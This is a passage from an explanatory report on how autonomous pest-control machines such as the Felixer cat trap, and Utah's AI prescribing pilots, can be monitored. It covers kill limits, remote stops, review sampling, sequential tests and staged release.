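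Limiting the hours when a trap can fire is simple but imprecise. The 2020 order required users to run the traps, as far as possible, when vulnerable wildlife is least active. A trap that fired only at night would spare most poultry but not bilbies, which are nocturnal. None of the trials described earlier reports testing a night-only setting.

A limit on doses, such as the usual ten cartridges in an Australian cat trap, still works when the software fails completely. If the fast machine in the table carried 200 doses, it would run out after one day, and the sudden fault would kill about 100 non-targets instead of 1,400. PestSmart's *Felixer grooming traps* (2020) mentions an exception for traps that are hard to service every month, which weakens the limit where a fault would go unnoticed for longest.

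A dose limit does little to contain the errors from a small error rate if the operator keeps reloading the machine. The limit could be more useful if operators checked the pictures from the last load before adding another.

The blocking tags that Stack describes can protect pet cats, which no camera could reliably tell from feral ones. But the trap can fire whenever it receives no signal from a tag, so a pet whose owner never bought one, or whose collar has fallen off, has no more protection than a feral cat. Reports on the trials described earlier do not mention any shots that a tag blocked, and most of the trials took place far from pets.

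The machine can also check itself and its surroundings. A trap could be programmed not to fire if one of its beams kept measuring the same short distance for hours. That check might have detected the rock that led one trap to select tammar wallabies. Moseby and colleagues tested their traps by pushing a cat-shaped piece of plastic in front of each one, after installation and again at the end of the trial, to confirm that it fired. A wallaby-shaped piece would test whether the trap avoids firing at wallabies at that site.

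Unfamiliar animals are harder to detect. *Vision-guided underwater robot to seek and destroy harmful starfish* (Carroll, 2015) reported that COTSbot left doubtful objects for a person to check. This works only if the software's confidence is low for objects it may misidentify. In the Japanese camera-trap tests, the software's confidence was often at least as high for an unknown species in Wakayama as for a known one.

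### During an action: stopping the machine

A cat trap's shot takes less than a fifth of a second, too little time for anyone to stop it, but a remote switch can prevent the next one. Commercial systems already connect traps to their owners, over a local network or directly to the cloud, and the New Zealand Department of Conservation lists at least six. Stingray also controls its salmon-farm lasers remotely.

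In HumanePro's *Why the ‘robo-trap’?*, a trapper who catches stray cats for sterilisation describes using a cage trap with a live camera. When the right cat arrived, the trapper was five miles away and closed the door by pressing a button on a phone. If the phone had lost its signal, the door would have stayed open and no cat would have been harmed.

If a machine has an ordinary remote stop and loses the signal, it keeps operating and nobody can stop it remotely. A safer design gives the machine permission that expires unless a new signal renews it. If the permission lasted six hours, a machine that takes 200 actions a day, spread evenly, could act at most 50 times after losing contact. However, the machine would get less done wherever the connection is poor.

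Remote stopping also depends on somebody knowing there is a reason to stop. Automatic shutdown can help, for instance by counting shots. Each trap in the Strzelecki Desert fired about once every 15 nights. If the shots were independent, a trap would fire three times in one night only about once in 22,000 nights, so a trap set to switch itself off after the third shot in a night would rarely shut down without good reason. A family of cats walking past together could also trigger a shutdown, but that would lose only a few nights of trapping.

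This rule would quickly stop a trap that fired at every passing wallaby but would never stop one that hit a single wallaby each month. No shutdown rule of this kind appears in the published trials.

### After an action: the machine's own record

The Felixer takes a photograph and logs its sensor readings whenever something crosses its beams, whether or not it fires. Photographs of animals it did not fire at are as useful as those of animals it did, because they show which cats it failed to target and how many non-targets walked past. The sensor readings help explain errors such as those involving wallabies.

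The traps took 17,425 pictures in the Strzelecki Desert, but the record has gaps because 640 showed an animal that nobody could identify and another 35 were overexposed. Pedler and colleagues list better pictures among the main improvements the trap needs.

The pictures also arrive late. The traps stored them on USB drives, which staff had to collect. The 2020 order allowed up to two months between visits, or four in remote areas without vehicle access.

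A photograph of a shot does not show whether the animal died. According to the figures Pedler and colleagues use, an average adult bilby would have to swallow the poison from one and a half cartridges to have a 50% chance of dying, and an average female red kangaroo would have to swallow the poison from ten. Most of the ten animals that the traps hit by mistake therefore probably survived.

### Reviewing a sample

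One person could check all 304 shots from the desert trial in under an hour, at ten seconds each. A salmon laser fires too many pulses to check them all, so someone has to review a random sample.

If 1% of actions are wrong, the chance of seeing at least one mistake among 299 random actions is:

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ = 95%

If 0.1% of a machine's actions are wrong, a sample of 300 actions has only a 26% chance of including a mistake. By the rule of three, raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 reviews (3 divided by 0.001).

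These figures assume that reviewers recognise every mistake they see. If they recognise 70% of them, the chance of catching a mistake in 299 reviews drops from 95% to 88%, and they need 427 reviews to get back to 95%.

The share of actions that reviewers check determines how much harm a machine is likely to do before one of its mistakes reaches them. If they check a random 10% of actions, the first mistake they receive is, on average, the machine's tenth, whatever its error rate. There is also about a 5% chance that the first 28 mistakes all fall outside the sample.

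Random samples often miss rare disasters. If one action in 10,000 kills a bilby, a random sample of 299 actions has a 3% chance of including such a death. Reviewers can also check every action where the software reported low confidence, or every action in bilby habitat. They still need the random sample, because the software can report high confidence in a wrong decision in places where nobody expects trouble.

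A sample of the machine's actions also leaves out the targets it failed to engage. To estimate how many there were, reviewers need a separate sample of the times when the machine did nothing.

### Other cameras, carcasses and surveys

A machine cannot photograph an animal it never detects, so an independent camera can add to the record. In the paddock trial, cameras facing the traps recorded ten approaches by cats that the traps had missed, but only 19 (43%) of the 44 that the traps had logged. If the cameras also recorded 43% of the approaches that the traps missed, then the traps missed about 23, and the cameras missed about 13 of those too.

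Carcass searches can show what died, including animals that ate poisoned meat, but they miss far more than cameras do. One sprayed cat walked 700 metres, and searching that far in every direction would mean covering about 150 hectares. Pedler and colleagues found the six dead cats in their study because the cats wore satellite collars. Three had no visible trace of the gel's pink dye, and only a laboratory test showed that they had swallowed the poison.

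The team also found three dead cats without collars that did have traces of gel. The traps had fired at nearly 300 cats by then, so staff came across only about 1% of the likely victims. If they found wrongly killed animals at the same rate, they would have a three in four chance of finding none of the 28 in the first example. Finding no carcasses is therefore almost no evidence that a machine is safe, unless people search systematically and know what share of the carcasses they miss.

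Population surveys can reveal harm that appears in no record of the machine's actions, such as a rise in rabbits after the cats have gone. They need an untreated control area, because animal numbers also change with the weather and the food supply:

remaining share = (after ÷ before, with the machine) ÷ (after ÷ before, without it)

In the paddock trial, cat tracks fell from 14 to four per kilometre while the control paddock hardly changed, so the traps appear to have cut cat activity by 71%. If tracks in the control paddock had halved, those in the trapped paddock would probably have fallen to seven per kilometre without the traps, and the traps would have accounted for only the further drop from seven to four, or 43%.

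Moseby and colleagues used a model based on camera pictures to estimate that 17 cats were left after the trial. A professional shooter then killed all the remaining cats, 19 in total, which allowed the researchers to check their estimate in a way that few others can.

Surveys of open country are much less exact. Pedler and colleagues' 30 cameras took 3.5 million pictures, which staff sorted by hand every eight weeks. The team decided against using more cameras because it could not have sorted the extra pictures in time to act on them. In the area without traps, the standard deviation of monthly cat activity was more than a third of the average. If a species' counts varied that much, it could lose a fifth of its population and nobody would be sure of the decline for months.

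The control area was also imperfect, because up to five traps had operated there during the previous year. The team left the first four months out of the comparison to let cat numbers settle.

Both surveys measured how well the traps controlled cats. To find out whether a machine is harming wallabies, somebody has to count wallabies.

### A test that returns the machine to human approval

One mistake does not show that the error rate is too high, but waiting for certainty gets people killed. Recalculating the error rate after each review does not work well either. If the permitted rate is 0.5%, one mistake in the first 100 reviews puts the measured rate at 1%, even though a machine that just meets the standard has about a 40% chance of making at least one.

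Factories and hospitals have long used sequential tests for this problem. A sequential test updates the evidence after every review and acts once the evidence is strong enough. In the following version, an error rate of 0.5% is acceptable and 2% is not:

1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each correct action subtracts one point, but the score never goes below zero.
3. Each mistake adds 91 points.
4. When the score reaches 200, the machine goes back to human approval.

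The points come from comparing the two error rates. A mistake is four times as likely at 2% as at 0.5%, while a correct action is about 1.5% less likely. On a logarithmic scale, one mistake counts as much as about 91 correct actions. When the score reaches 200, the results since it was last zero are about 20 times as likely at the 2% rate as at the 0.5% rate.

| Reviewed actions | Result | Score afterwards |
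|---|---|---|
| 1–39 | All correct | 0 |
| 40 | Mistake | 91 |
| 41–94 | All correct | 37 |
| 95 | Mistake | 128 |
| 96–129 | All correct | 94 |
| 130 | Mistake | 185 |
| 131–169 | All correct | 146 |
| 170 | Mistake | 237, so the machine returns to approval |

If the true error rate is 2%, this test takes about 200 reviews on average to stop the machine. If the rate is 0.5%, it gives a false alarm about once in 3,600 reviews. With 200 actions a day and a 10% sample, the test would take about ten days to stop a machine with the 2% rate, and the machine would kill about 40 non-targets in that time. Reviewing every action would reduce this to one day and about four deaths, but a machine with the 0.5% rate would then have a false alarm every 18 days instead of twice a year.

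No report on the pest-control trials describes using such a test, but the kangaroo records from the Strzelecki Desert show how it might have worked. In standard mode, the traps fired at five of 222 passing kangaroos. Five mistakes add 455 points and 217 correct decisions subtract at most 217, so the score would have passed 200 whatever order the kangaroos came in. In conservative mode, the traps fired at four of 979, and the score would have reached 200 only if at least three of those mistakes had come close together.

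Kangaroos tolerate the poison well, so the operators had little reason to stop the traps. The limits on mistakes should depend on the species poisoned, and for a threatened species that the poison easily kills, one mistake may be enough reason to stop.

The test can measure wrong shots as a share of all shots or as a share of the non-target animals that pass the trap. The first measure would return the trap to human approval as cats became rare, because a larger share of its shots would be at other animals. That may be right, since the trap would then do more harm for each cat it killed. The second measure, like the one for kangaroos, is better for detecting changes in the software or the site.

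### Releasing a machine in stages

In a staged release, a machine must perform well enough at each stage before its supervision is reduced. The parks service used a simple version of this when it allowed only the conservative mode for the first 24 months of the desert trial. Utah has gone further with AI systems that prescribe medicine.

Nolla Health began offering AI-written acne prescriptions in one state in October 2026. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician must approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out. After that, at least 10% are checked each month.

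The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says a company can apply to leave the first stage only if its AI agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and has never missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that must block the prescription. Reaching a certain number of patients is not enough. The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then goes back to full human review.

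Legion Health's pilot, also in Utah, requires more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to Utah Office of AI Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. The larger second test is useful because the first allows up to four disagreements, and a system that disagreed with physicians 3% of the time would still have about a one in eight chance of passing it.

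Utah also changed the rules for Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The system could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now it needs 250 for each group of medicines, so its record on common drugs can't qualify it to advance on rarely used ones. Pest control needs the same rule for each species, because a trap can build up an excellent record on birds and vehicles before it encounters a wallaby.

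Going back a stage is easy for a starfish robot that can send pictures to a boat, but a cat trap fires too quickly for anyone to approve its shots. Its operator would have to switch it to photo-only mode, or at least to the conservative setting. A robot's operator also has to keep enough trained people to resume approvals. Otherwise, going back a stage means switching off the machine, which gives the operator a strong reason to explain away bad results.

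The results must also reach someone who can stop the machine, unlike the analyst's note about the school in Minab, which never reached the target database.

### Who should hold the records

The operator usually knows the machine best but also has the most to lose from a bad result. The traps' pictures go to the Felixer Management System, a national database on the manufacturer's website. Two of the researchers in the desert trial, John Read and Katherine Moseby, owned shares in the manufacturer. They helped design and monitor the study but did not collect or analyse the data from the traps or have the final say over the text. Routine pest control usually has no such separation between the people with a financial interest and those who assess the results.

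Utah had the same difficulty with Doctronic. The results for the first five months relied on the company's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For Nolla, a physician chosen by the state licensing board oversees the reviews.

Operators who check their own results can get them wrong without being dishonest. Suppose an operator reviews 299 pictures, cannot identify the animal in 15 of them and counts all 15 as cats. If three of those were wallabies, the operator will report no mistakes when the true error rate is 1%. About 5% of the labels are doubtful, so an outsider who rechecked 59 of the pictures at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one doubtful label.

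The outside reviewer should choose the sample, and only after the operator has handed over the complete record. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic's monthly reports to the state to include excerpts from a random sample of cases, but the company prepares the reports. The regulator can ask for more and end the agreement at any time.

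For a machine that uses poison, an inspector can also check for missing records by counting the doses. If 200 went in and 140 are left, there should be records of 60 shots. A picture could be missing because a camera broke, but the operator would have to explain it.

Monitors learn little from random samples of ordinary use about how a machine behaves when someone tries to fool it. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes an outside test that found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack, although the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. An independent auditor could similarly test a starfish-killing robot by removing its poison and putting models of harmless animals in its path.

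Incident reports add cases that sampling missed. The 2020 order in New South Wales required users to tell the regulator about any non-target animal that a cartridge killed. Users could report only the deaths they knew about, so an animal that walked away and died in the bush would probably go unreported. The 2022 order dropped this requirement.

People harmed by a machine, and the owners of animals it harms, also need somewhere to complain other than the operator. The warning signs required by the 2020 order gave the contact details of the national parks service, which ran the traps. Doctronic, by contrast, has to tell patients how to complain directly to the state.

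A lack of reported incidents may mean only that nobody has collected the data. Ban 1080's *The EPA Investigation* presents a form covering January 2020 to October 2024 and says the New South Wales regulator left all seven fields blank, including one for non-target poisonings. The group campaigns against the poison, and the form does not show how many animals died. But if the account is right, the regulator could not use these statistics to tell a safe programme from a harmful one.

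The NSW EPA plans to inspect in 2026–27 whether people who use the trap and poison ejectors are following the rules, according to its *Pesticides outcomes approach*. Inspectors can look for missing signs and untrained users, but the current order does not require users to keep the trap's photographs. Unless the EPA adds that requirement, an operator could pass the inspection without any outsider seeing what the trap had shot.
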